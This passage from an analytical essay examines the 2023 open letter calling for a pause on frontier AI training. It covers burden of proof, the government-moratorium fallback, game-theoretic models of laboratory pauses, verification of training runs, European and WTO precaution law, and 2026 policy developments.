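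The burden of proof also affects what evidence companies produce. If the public must prove danger, a company benefits from not looking for it, because testing could produce evidence against its product. A company that must prove safety can't sell its product until it has evidence that the product is safe. I think this is the best argument for putting the burden on developers, because it holds even if they start out knowing no more than anyone else.

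The premise about imposed risk supports payment afterwards for ordinary harms and proof of safety beforehand for harms too large to compensate. If criminals use a new model to break into hospital computers, the developer keeps the subscription revenue and the hospitals pay for the repairs. A restaurant also imposes some risk on its customers, but nobody makes the owner prove that no dish will ever poison anyone. The law can wait for harm and then make the owner pay. FLI's own policy also makes developers liable for harm from any model above the lowest level, even if thieves have stolen it. Liability fails when nobody is left to sue or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

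Those who profit from a risk are also poor judges of it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares AI developers with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and thinks any ethics panel would flag the developers' conflict of interest. That conflict is a reason to have an outside judge, but it also makes the developers' evidence less trustworthy. Drug regulators face the same problem and respond by demanding raw trial data and inspecting trial sites. AI auditors would need similar access. Yampolskiy adds that a person who knows how to build AI does not necessarily know how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put the emergency exits. So the judges would need expertise in safety as well as independence.

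The risk of irreversible harm is a reason not to leave the burden of proof with the public. In 1991 the ambassador of Vanuatu, speaking for small island states in the climate negotiations, said they could not wait for conclusive proof of global warming: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues make the same argument about AI. If critics must prove that a system can cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe may be the first proof that everyone accepts. Opponents can answer that delay also does irreversible harm, because patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI might have found. That harm is real, but in most cases a society that has waited can change its mind. The argument from irreversible harm applies only to systems that might do permanent damage.

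### The case for leaving the burden with critics

A common objection to any duty to prove safety is that nobody can prove a negative. The developer would have to show that a system will never cause serious harm, and no finite number of tests can show that. Because nobody could meet the burden, a temporary pause would become a permanent ban. Some descriptions of precaution invite this objection. In 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington defined the precautionary principle as a rule that makes a technology's proponents prove that it will not cause harm, and advised governments against it.

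The objection treats safety as the complete absence of risk, which regulators rarely require. When engineers prove that a bridge will not collapse under a given load, people understand that the proof assumes stated conditions and a margin for error. Researchers at Anthropic concede that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. They ask instead for a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. FLI's demand for formal proof at its fourth level is open to this objection, but placing the burden of proof on developers in general is not.

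Part of the problem remains for general-purpose models, because a safety case covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A railway signal has one context, but the same language model may be used as a tutor and as part of a bank's software. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recommends regulating specific applications for reasons of this kind. It notes that regulators keep watching a drug after approval because nobody can anticipate every effect. Rules for applications would suit a tutor or a banking tool, but they would miss the dangers that most worried the letter's drafters, such as a model that escapes control before anyone has chosen an application for it.

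Another objection is that people who want to restrict something should have to justify the restriction. ITIF argues from experience that most innovations benefit society and pose modest risks, so governments should allow them by default and add safeguards where necessary. It says that doing otherwise would, among other harms, slow development, raise prices and reduce consumer choice. Druzin and colleagues quote a similar argument from the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more.

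ITIF's default is reasonable for the usual case, on which it is based. But almost no earlier technology came with warnings from its own leading developers that it might cause a catastrophe, and the letter targeted only a handful of training runs, so its supporters can accept ITIF's default for nearly everything else. McGinnis's advice to wait has a further problem, because regulators will learn little if nobody has to produce the evidence. However, opponents of many technologies have believed that the one they opposed was an exception, and ITIF can fairly ask who decides which cases are exceptional.

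Restrictions can also protect established companies from competition. The letter is open to this objection because it invited the leading laboratories to help write the protocols that later competitors would have to follow. A rule that applied only to very large training runs would spare most small firms, and outside experts might notice a requirement that mainly excluded rivals, but neither safeguard would help a newcomer large enough to threaten the leaders.

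The objection most specific to the letter is that a general pause requires proof that AI as a whole is safe. A drug company has to prove that its own drug is safe, but could not reasonably be asked to prove that medicine in general is safe. Under the pause, a laboratory with excellent evidence that its next model was safe would still have to stop. Each laboratory would also have some reason to leave the safety research to the others, since all of them would benefit when the pause ended.

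Supporters reply that some dangers belong to a whole class of technology. They point out that governments do not negotiate a separate treaty for each design of nuclear weapon, and argue that large neural networks that nobody understands may be a similar case. They also argue that a pause with exceptions for systems shown to be safe is hardly different from licensing, in which every system is forbidden until a regulator approves it.

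The second reply is right about many proposed pauses, but the letter's pause has no exceptions. For at least six months, no evidence would have allowed a laboratory to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so strictly nobody would have borne a burden of proof. The burden on each laboratory comes from the confidence clause, which applies to one system at a time. The objection therefore succeeds against the six-month pause but not against the rule that the pause was meant to introduce.

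### Showing danger first

Some participants in the debate over a pause would divide the burden of proof into two stages. Critics of a technology must first show that it could be dangerous in principle. Once they have, each developer must show that its own system is safe. Before anyone understood nuclear chain reactions, it would have been absurd to make an ore refiner prove that he could not destroy a city. Waiting for the first accident before asking the builders of reactors and bombs about their precautions would have been just as absurd after physicists had explained how a chain reaction could destroy one.

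This division answers much of the case against placing the burden of proof on developers. Most innovations would never reach the second stage, so ITIF's default would still apply to them, and a developer would bear that burden only for its own system.

Supporters and opponents of the letter disagree about whether the developers' critics had met the first stage of the burden of proof by March 2023. Supporters think they had. They can cite the research in the letter's footnotes, warnings from the companies' own leaders and a 2022 survey, mentioned by Druzin and colleagues, in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Opponents can reply that a survey records what researchers believe, and that the next model may not be dangerous even if some future AI would be. If critics have to show danger at a particular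 level of capability, they had not done so for systems just beyond GPT-4.

A developer has since met the first stage itself for some dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI told the public that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, and that a significant number of projects involving them would stay paused until they met a new security standard. On the two-stage view, OpenAI then owed an answer for each such system, but it gave that answer to itself, under a standard it had written.

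OpenAI's announcement also shows a weakness in the two-stage rule. A company that tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and reports them takes on the burden of proof, while a competitor that does not test can keep training. The rule therefore penalises honest reporting unless governments make the first round of testing compulsory.

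## The government moratorium as a fallback

The letter calls for compulsion in only one sentence, which states that if the laboratories' pause "cannot be enacted quickly", governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The rest of the proposal relies on the companies' goodwill, so the proposal's force depends on this fallback clause.

### What brings governments in

In this clause, "such a pause" means the one described in the previous sentence, which is public, verifiable and joined by all key actors. A pause that lacked any of these features would therefore still have called for a moratorium. If OpenAI and Google had stopped training in April 2023 and Anthropic had not, a key actor would have been missing. If all three had stopped but let nobody check, the pause would not have been verifiable.

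"Cannot" covers failure to coordinate as well as refusal. Laboratories that all wanted to stop might have disagreed about the terms, or their lawyers might have warned them that agreeing with competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law. Outsiders would have struggled to tell these cases apart. A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on it, and their silence could have meant refusal, indifference or private negotiation. The drafters were right not to require governments to establish why a pause had failed, because the danger that worried them was the same in every case.

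"Quickly" is vaguer. The letter asked for an immediate pause, so the limit seems to be a few weeks, and on that reading the laboratories had run out of time before the summer of 2023. But the letter set no deadline and appointed nobody to announce that time had run out.

The letter also did not specify which governments should act or under what powers. The companies were nearly all American, so one government could have stopped almost every training run the letter covered. But Congress had never passed a law letting officials forbid a company to train an AI model. Presidents have emergency powers over industry, and Biden used one of them that October to make developers report their largest training runs, but an order to halt would have been much harder to defend in court. A new statute usually takes months or years. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself wrote in its April 2023 brief that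 the levers of governance are "generally slow and deliberate". So if the companies could not pause quickly, the fallback was for legislatures to stop them, which would almost certainly take longer.

The clause does not repeat the six-month term, so the moratorium could have been longer or shorter than the voluntary pause. It also sets no penalties. Whether a pause needs them depends on what the laboratories want.

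### Two laboratories and two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show why. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or to train a larger model. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each laboratory, with A's payoff first. In an assurance game, each laboratory prefers to pause if the other does.

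| Assurance game | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A trains | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If laboratory B pauses, laboratory A gets 3 from pausing and 2 from training, so A pauses. If B trains, A gets 0 from pausing and 1 from training, so A trains. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from training, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half. Two laboratories that both want to stop may therefore both keep training because neither trusts the other enough. Public verification solves this problem by letting each laboratory see whether its rival has stopped.

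A prisoner's dilemma differs only in that training alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the laboratory that gets ahead expects to win most of the market.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A trains | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by training whatever B does, because its expected payoff is 1 + 3*q* from training and 3*q* from pausing. Even if A could verify that B had paused, it would still want to train. B reasons the same way, so both laboratories train and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each that they would get if both paused.

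A large enough fine would deter a laboratory from training during a moratorium. If the fine is *F* and the government catches violators with probability *d*, training stops being worthwhile once *dF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half the violators, the fine has to exceed 2, which equals the difference in payoff between a joint pause and a race. A fine of a few million dollars would not deter a company that hoped to win a market worth billions.

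FLI supposed that the companies would themselves like a pause, which fits both tables, since 3 is better than 1 in each. But its conclusion that a public commitment would relieve the pressure on them holds only in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's sincere promise to pause does not weaken the temptation to train.

Nobody knew in 2023 what payoffs each laboratory faced, and these may have differed between laboratories. One laboratory with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma would be enough to restart the race, because once the others saw it training, they would do better to train too. For this reason, it makes sense that the letter called for a pause by all key actors, with a government moratorium as a fallback.

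The tables also simplify the pause to a single decision. Suppose instead that the laboratories decide afresh each month and can see what the other did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that breaks the pause gains 1 in that month, but its rival then resumes training too, and the first laboratory loses 2 in every later month. Verification can sustain such a pause without fines, as long as the laboratories care about the later months. It works less well when everybody knows the final month, because a laboratory that cheats in that month faces no later losses. If both expect cheating in the final month, they have less reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month. The letter's term of "at least" six months is unhelpful to anybody who wants to know when the pause ends, but that uncertainty would have helped somewhat here.

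The threat of a government moratorium could also work without one being imposed. If a company expects a compulsory moratorium soon after it refuses to pause, it cannot hope to stay ahead by continuing alone, and it loses little by joining the voluntary pause. I think this is the best case for the clause. But the threat works only if companies believe it, and in March 2023 the American government had neither a statute authorizing a moratorium nor any stated intention to impose one.

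### Rivals abroad

Critics immediately objected that other countries would catch up while the leading laboratories paused. FLI replied in its FAQ that nobody "wins" by launching systems that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'".

The argument that nobody wins implies that countries, too, are in an assurance game, because a country would gain less by training alone. That may well be true, but governments act on what they believe, and one that thought the danger exaggerated would still expect to gain by getting ahead.

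The argument that six months was too short for China to catch up was probably right in 2023. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that surpassed the original GPT-4 with far less compute, appeared 21 months after GPT-4. Other Chinese companies may have caught up sooner, but a lead of well over six months still seems a fair guess. A pause might also have slowed them, since followers learn a great deal from the leaders' newest models. The lead might not have survived a two-year pause, though, and the pause could easily have lasted that long if the letter is read as requiring laboratories to finish shared protocols or be confident in each system first. The argument is weaker still for a compulsory moratorium with no stated term. FLI could not promise worried politicians a short pause and also promise worried scientists that it would last until systems were safe.

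The American government can fine a company in California for training during a moratorium, but nobody can fine China. States can only watch each other, resume training if a rival cheats, and restrict what the rival can buy. The United States had already begun restricting sales in October 2022, when it required licences to export advanced chips to certain destinations. FLI's brief noted that Chinese companies got around the rules by renting computing power from cloud providers.

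### What verification would take

Any moratorium, national or international, needs a way to detect forbidden training. The brief proposed several detection measures, though not to enforce a pause. Suppliers of large quantities of chips and cloud computing would check who their customers were, so that officials would know where the big clusters are. Governments would monitor the use of data centres. Chips would carry firmware that alerted regulators to large, unauthorised training runs, so that a company could not disguise training as ordinary service to its customers.

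The Future of Life Institute explained why a government moratorium might work. In 2023, training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, so inspectors would have had weeks to notice a run. By 2025 the largest data centre could finish such a run in about a day and a half, and a company could make detection harder by dividing it between sites.

None of this machinery existed when FLI published the letter. Using chips to police training was still a research proposal. On a strict reading of the letter, nobody could have enacted a verifiable pause quickly, so the fallback clause took effect as soon as the letter appeared. A government would also have lacked these tools, but it could demand records, take testimony under oath and prosecute executives who lied. Those powers would have been a tolerable substitute while only a few companies could train such models.

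### A moratorium under European precaution rules

A government willing to impose a temporary moratorium could have drawn on existing rules for provisional measures against uncertain risks. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission means to apply the principle, mainly to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. It binds no other government and was not written with AI in mind, but it sets out what a careful regulator should check.

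Before acting, officials should identify the possible harm and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as the data allow. They don't need to prove cause and effect or put a number on the risk. They should also take account of a minority view among scientists if its holders are recognised as credible, as Bengio and Russell plainly were. The letter's footnotes identified possible harms, but no government had commissioned an evaluation of training beyond GPT-4, so a government that imposed a moratorium in April 2023 would have acted without one.

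The Commission then sets six criteria for the measure itself. The hardest for the letter to meet is proportionality. Under this criterion, a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but officials should first look for less restrictive ones, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. The letter's moratorium is already partial, because it would leave existing products and smaller models alone. But FLI's own brief supplied an alternative, a rule that would give companies large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment. This would stop the reckless training runs and allow the careful ones. Defenders of the moratorium have to argue that such a rule would take too long to write, and that the next model might do irreversible harm first. The Commission gives them some support, since it tells officials to count harms that may appear only decades after exposure, when nobody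 can prevent them.

Non-discrimination means treating comparable situations alike. The moratorium would allow GPT-4 to stay on sale but forbid a slightly more powerful model, although the two might pose nearly the same risk. A regulator could justify the difference on the grounds that outsiders had tested GPT-4 and nobody had tested its successor, but a limit set at GPT-4's level would still favour OpenAI. Consistency, which means resembling measures taken in similar fields, is easier to satisfy, because governments had already suspended funding for some dangerous virus research.

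Officials should also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They can include effects that economists don't measure and give public health more weight than money. The letter offers little for this comparison beyond its picture of a long "AI summer" with existing systems. A government would have had to estimate what people would lose by waiting for better models, which would depend heavily on the length of the wait.

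The review criterion matters most for the exit condition. The European Commission wants a measure to last as long as the data remain inconclusive and society considers the risk too high, with regular reassessment as the science develops. By that standard, the letter's six-month limit is the wrong kind because it depends on the calendar rather than on what is known. The confidence clause is closer to the right kind, but a government would have had to add a schedule of reviews and name a reviewer.

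Finally, a measure may require producers to supply the evidence, though the Commission says this should be decided case by case. The letter's burden of proof on developers is broadly consistent with this. But the Commission notes that even where the law treats a substance as hazardous until proven safe, officials may make exceptions for testing. Laboratories cannot test a model they are forbidden to train, so a moratorium with no exception for controlled experiments would prevent them from gathering some of the evidence needed to end it.

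### How trade law treats temporary bans

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a stricter rule, which governments have litigated. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires countries to base restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally when evidence is insufficient. This agreement would not cover an AI moratorium, but the article is a useful test because it was written to stop temporary bans from becoming permanent.

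Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, explains that the WTO's judges read Article 5.7 as setting four requirements. The scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the country must act on the pertinent information available. It must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable period. A country that fails any one of these requirements loses the article's protection.

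Japan lost in this way over a rule meant to keep out the codling moth, a pest of fruit trees. The rule required exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of fruit, even after they had shown that it worked on one. The United States pointed out that the rule had been in force for 48 years and could "hardly be called 'provisional'". The judges held that Japan had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed the measure within a reasonable time.

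The fallback clause would probably meet the two requirements for starting a measure but fail the two for keeping it. Evidence about the next models was certainly insufficient, and the warnings of prominent researchers were pertinent information. But the letter gave governments no research to do and no review date. It called on the laboratories to develop safety protocols with outside experts during the pause, and laboratories that had refused to pause would be reluctant to cooperate once a government forced them to stop.

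Lang thinks the judges were wrong to make the whole measure depend on research and review. If a government had good reason to impose a ban and then neglected the research, the danger remains, so it makes little sense to lift the ban because officials were idle. He would keep the ban and treat the neglect as a separate breach. The United States had argued that this would let countries keep provisional measures indefinitely. For AI, I find Lang's argument stronger where the feared harm is catastrophic, provided that somebody can force the government to do the research. Companies would prefer the judges' rule, under which an agency that does nothing loses its ban.

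A closer parallel to the letter is the European Union's refusal to approve genetically modified crops. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision by member states to grant no more approvals until they had agreed on a stricter system. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the United States Trade Representative's summary of the case, a panel found in 2006 that a general moratorium had operated from June 1999 to August 2003, although the Europeans denied that it existed. The panel faulted the moratorium for causing "undue delays", not for lacking scientific evidence, and found that the authorities had unlawfully delayed 24 of the 27 individual products at issue. Applicants had waited years for new rules whatever the merits of their products, and a careful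 AI laboratory could have faced the same wait under the letter.

### What FLI asked for and what governments did

FLI's brief came out three weeks after the letter, when no laboratory had announced a pause, but none of its seven recommendations was a moratorium. FLI instead asked governments for permanent institutions. It still called a pause necessary in the conclusion, describing it as a way to "hold the moving target still" while policymakers worked.

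The proposed national agencies would define which advanced systems fell under their oversight, demand impact assessments and act on the risks they found. Auditors would certify a high-risk system only if its developer could show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. FLI also wanted any new national AI laboratory to devote at least a quarter of its resources to technical safety research. It cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked on such research full time.

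No government imposed the moratorium. On 29 March 2023, as the letter reached the wider public, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied with their own open letter. They distanced themselves from FLI's more alarming statements but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and asked for an international summit. FLI reported that UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, had used the letter to urge its members to apply its principles on AI ethics.

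The most forceful intervention that spring came from Italy's data protection authority and was unrelated to the letter. At the end of March, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned after about four weeks. Unlike the letter's moratorium, the Italian order had a legal basis, a penalty behind it and written exit conditions. But it concerned privacy in a product already released, not OpenAI's training runs.

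Later measures followed FLI's recommendations more closely than the fallback clause. They included the companies' promises to the White House, Biden's reporting rule, the duties in the European Union's AI Act, and institutes to test advanced models, which the British and American governments announced in November 2023. Neither institute could forbid a model. China required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before public release, though its officials were mainly concerned with content. Governments had started monitoring large training runs and, in some places, checking products, but they had not made permission to train depend on a risk assessment.

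### The American position in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the American government was holding back finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Officials had decided that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models. The episode answers one question the fallback clause left open by showing that a government can act within weeks, using a law made for another purpose. But the restrictions applied to the release of models, not their training. They also came with few rules and little transparency, which would count heavily against them under the Commission's guidelines.

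On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI. No executive from either company had signed the 2023 letter. thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the new letter.

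These signatories asked for much less than FLI had. They wanted the American government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They set no trigger, term or moratorium because they thought the world still lacked those tools. Three years later, people who could have verified a pause from the inside were therefore contradicting the assumption behind FLI's demand for a "verifiable" pause, that someone knew how to run one across the industry.

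Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. That is equally true of the assurance game, in which a laboratory that pauses while its rival trains also gets 0. The prisoner's dilemma label matters because it suggests that only penalties would help, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training on their own in 2026, so a short pause must hurt a leading company less than either table implies. However, both delays lasted days or weeks, and neither company promised to keep pausing while a rival overtook it.

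Amodei made a fuller proposal in September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reported three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators provide a form of verification, so admitting them is the right first step if the laboratories are in an assurance game. It is also the easiest step to take alone, because a company that admits evaluators can go on training.

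US President Donald Trump refused to go further. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. That same day he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

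The accord resembles the 2023 letter's call for outside audits, but without the pause that the audits were meant to accompany. An external auditor could reassure companies that already want to be cautious. If one of them decides it would gain more by ignoring the auditor, the government has given itself no penalty to impose.

Some members of Congress have considered such a power. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a bipartisan proposal under which the government might intervene to shut down dangerous AI systems. The proposal is closer to the fallback clause than anything the White House has offered, although it would apply only to dangerous systems, not to every system beyond a fixed line. Such a bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

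## Weak and strong precaution, and where the letter falls

The proposal before Congress would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The 2023 letter would have halted the training of every system more powerful than GPT-4, whether or not it was dangerous. The letter is clearly more precautionary, but it is harder to say by how much, because writers on precaution measure it in several ways and use "strong" to mean different things.

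### From Rio to Wingspread

The usual example of weak precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment and development in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

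Under Principle 15, a minister who opposes a limit on a pesticide may no longer object merely that the science is unsettled. She may still object that the limit would cost too much or that the damage would be slight, and the principle does not specify who has to prove what. Even Sunstein (2002), a leading critic of precaution, accepts in *The Paralyzing Principle* that versions as weak as this are sensible.

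The usual example of strong precaution is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed in January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Under it, people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Kaivanto points out that the statement does not mention costs or countries' differing resources, and that it covers harm of any size.

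Writers who quote the statement often leave out two further requirements, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes them. The process must be open, informed and democratic and include the people whom the activity might affect, and it must examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, wrote in *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) that proponents would have to demonstrate that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. The network added that slowing down to learn more about a possible harm is sometimes the best alternative, which is close to what the letter's drafters asked for 25 years later.

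Some formulations are stricter than Wingspread in at least one respect. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Wingspread calls only for "precautionary measures", which might mean no more than a warning label. Kaivanto adds a "super-strong" form, in which an activity must stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this form requires certainty, a higher standard of proof than any criminal court applies.

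### One scale or several

In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, Stewart (2002) sorted the precautionary principle into four versions and rejected the strong ones. Suppose a factory uses a solvent that may cause cancer.

- Under non-preclusion, the regulator may act although the evidence is incomplete. This is roughly the Rio position.
- Under the margin-of-safety version, the regulator finds the level of exposure at which nobody has observed or predicted harm, and sets the limit below it.
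- Under the best-available-technology version, the factory must install the best controls that exist, unless it shows that the solvent poses no appreciable risk.
- Under the prohibitory version, the factory may not use the solvent at all until it has shown this.

Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, distinguish three versions of the precautionary principle. In the mildest, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the next, uncertainty justifies action. In the most aggressive, uncertainty shifts the burden of proof, so the activity must stop until its proponent demonstrates that it poses no risk or an acceptable risk. They also treat precaution as a matter of degree. A regulation is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect relative to when the harm would appear, and the more stringently it restricts the suspected source.

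Wiener and Rogers used this idea to test the common belief that Europe is more precautionary than the United States. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about the risk of mad cow disease in donated blood. They concluded that which of the two was more precautionary depended on the particular risk. A single rule can likewise be strict in one respect and lenient in another.

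The philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. A damage condition specifies what kind of harm is bad enough, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of it there must be, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold. *A Precautionary Tale* reports that another philosopher, Per Sandin, used four dimensions: threat, uncertainty, action and command, which is how binding the rule is. Together they form a rule that, roughly, if there is an uncertain threat, some kind of action is mandatory.

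Each dimension can vary independently. Rio is the weaker text, but its command is firmer because it uses "shall" where Wingspread uses "should". Druzin and colleagues start from the Rio idea that uncertainty does not excuse delay, and argue that international law therefore obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Their knowledge condition is an ordinary weak one, but their command is as strong as international law allows, and the action could be anything from inspections to a ban.

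A precautionary rule whose damage condition covers only catastrophes is weaker than one that covers any harm, because it restricts fewer activities. A rule is also weaker if its knowledge condition requires more evidence.

### The letter, feature by feature

The marks below follow those conventions. The middle column assumes the pause ends after a period of time. The right-hand column assumes it ends only when the confidence clause is met, so nobody may train a more powerful system until there is justified confidence in it. Quotations are from the letter.

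| Feature | If the pause ends with time | If the confidence clause governs |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of harm | weak: "profound risks to society and humanity" | weak: the same words |
| Evidence required to act | strong: AI systems "can pose" these risks | strong: the same words |
| Scope of the ban | weak: training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | intermediate: "Powerful AI systems" |
| Duration | weak: "at least 6 months" | strong: "only once we are confident" |
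| Default | intermediate: "immediately pause", but training resumes after the term | strong: no development until confidence exists |
| Burden of proof | weak: laboratories "should use this pause" to write protocols, but need not prove anything to resume | strong: confidence "must be well justified" |
| Standard of proof | weak: none, since a date needs no proof | strong: confidence must "increase with the magnitude" of the effects; "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
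| Compulsion | intermediate: "we call on all AI labs", then "governments should step in" | intermediate: the same words |

On seriousness, the letter counts as weak precaution because it reserves its rule for very large harms. Its concerns include propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of civilisation, but a chatbot that gives bad legal advice would not be serious enough to trigger the rule. The confidence clause requires effects to be "positive", so a powerful system with mildly bad effects would fail it. But that clause is a test for letting a powerful system through, and it doesn't change the kind of harm that justified having a rule.

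The mark for evidence is more open to dispute. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching project at the University of Texas, applied the damage and knowledge conditions to AI. It found that AI surely meets the first but doubted that it meets the second, because experts disagree so much about the dangers. That is a good objection to a rule that requires expert agreement, but the letter's drafters did not write such a rule. They asked for a pause based on research that AI "can" pose profound risks, and most precautionary principles were written for cases where experts disagree.

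The philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that a threat be plausible, meaning there are scientific arguments for it. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if we think it almost impossible. The research in the letter's footnotes meets this test for very advanced AI, but the letter's rule would have stopped the next model after GPT-4 without any evidence against that model, so the letter is marked as strong precaution.

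Whatever one thinks of the remedy, the drafters combined a high bar for harm with a low bar for evidence, as defenders of precaution commonly do. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of precaution, also in the encyclopedia, the harm, the evidence and the remedy should be in proportion. Steel says a regulator should start from the harm it wants to avoid, then choose the least demanding evidence condition that can be applied consistently. A rule reserved for profound harms can reasonably require less evidence than a rule about minor ones.

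The pause is narrow in scope, covering only training at the frontier. Stewart's margin-of-safety version of precaution would have restricted much more. Toxicologists often take a dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. If regulators had treated training compute this way, taking GPT-4 as the dose that had so far proved acceptable, the limit would have been about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ to train GPT-3, which it released in 2020, so even repeating that training run would have exceeded the limit.

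There is no reason to think that the factor of 100 used for doses is right for AI compute, but the drafters left no margin at all. They set the limit at the most powerful system anyone had released, with total prohibition above it. The letter therefore lacks the margin that Stewart's second version requires, yet above the limit it is as strict as his fourth. A rule can meet the strictest of his versions without meeting the weaker ones.

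On the confidence reading, the scope is wider because the clause covers "powerful" systems in general and is not tied to GPT-4. The scope is still only intermediate, since the rule would not cover a spam filter or a program that reads X-rays.

### The case for calling it moderate

If the pause ends automatically after six months, there is a good case that the letter is mild. Six months is short compared with earlier moratoria, and the pause would have affected only a few companies and left existing systems alone. When the pause ended, a laboratory could have resumed training without having to justify it to anyone.

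Many people understood the request this way. Druzin and colleagues describe it as a call for an "immediate six-month pause" on AI's further development. Their description omits the letter's "at least", which made six months a minimum. It is also broader than the request, since the drafters denied that they wanted a pause on AI development in general.

The time-limited pause fits the middle version of precaution in Wiener and Rogers's classification, where uncertainty is itself a reason to act. That is stronger than the weak precaution of Rio's Principle 15, which would have prevented the laboratories from objecting that the danger was uncertain but would not have required a pause. A government applying Principle 15 would still have had to ask whether a pause was cost-effective, which the letter's drafters did not try to show.

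In one respect the supposedly moderate letter is even stricter than Wingspread, because it has no exception for a company with excellent evidence. If a laboratory had proved its next model harmless by May 2023, a strict regulator of the Wingspread kind would have let it begin training in May, while the letter would have made it wait until late September.

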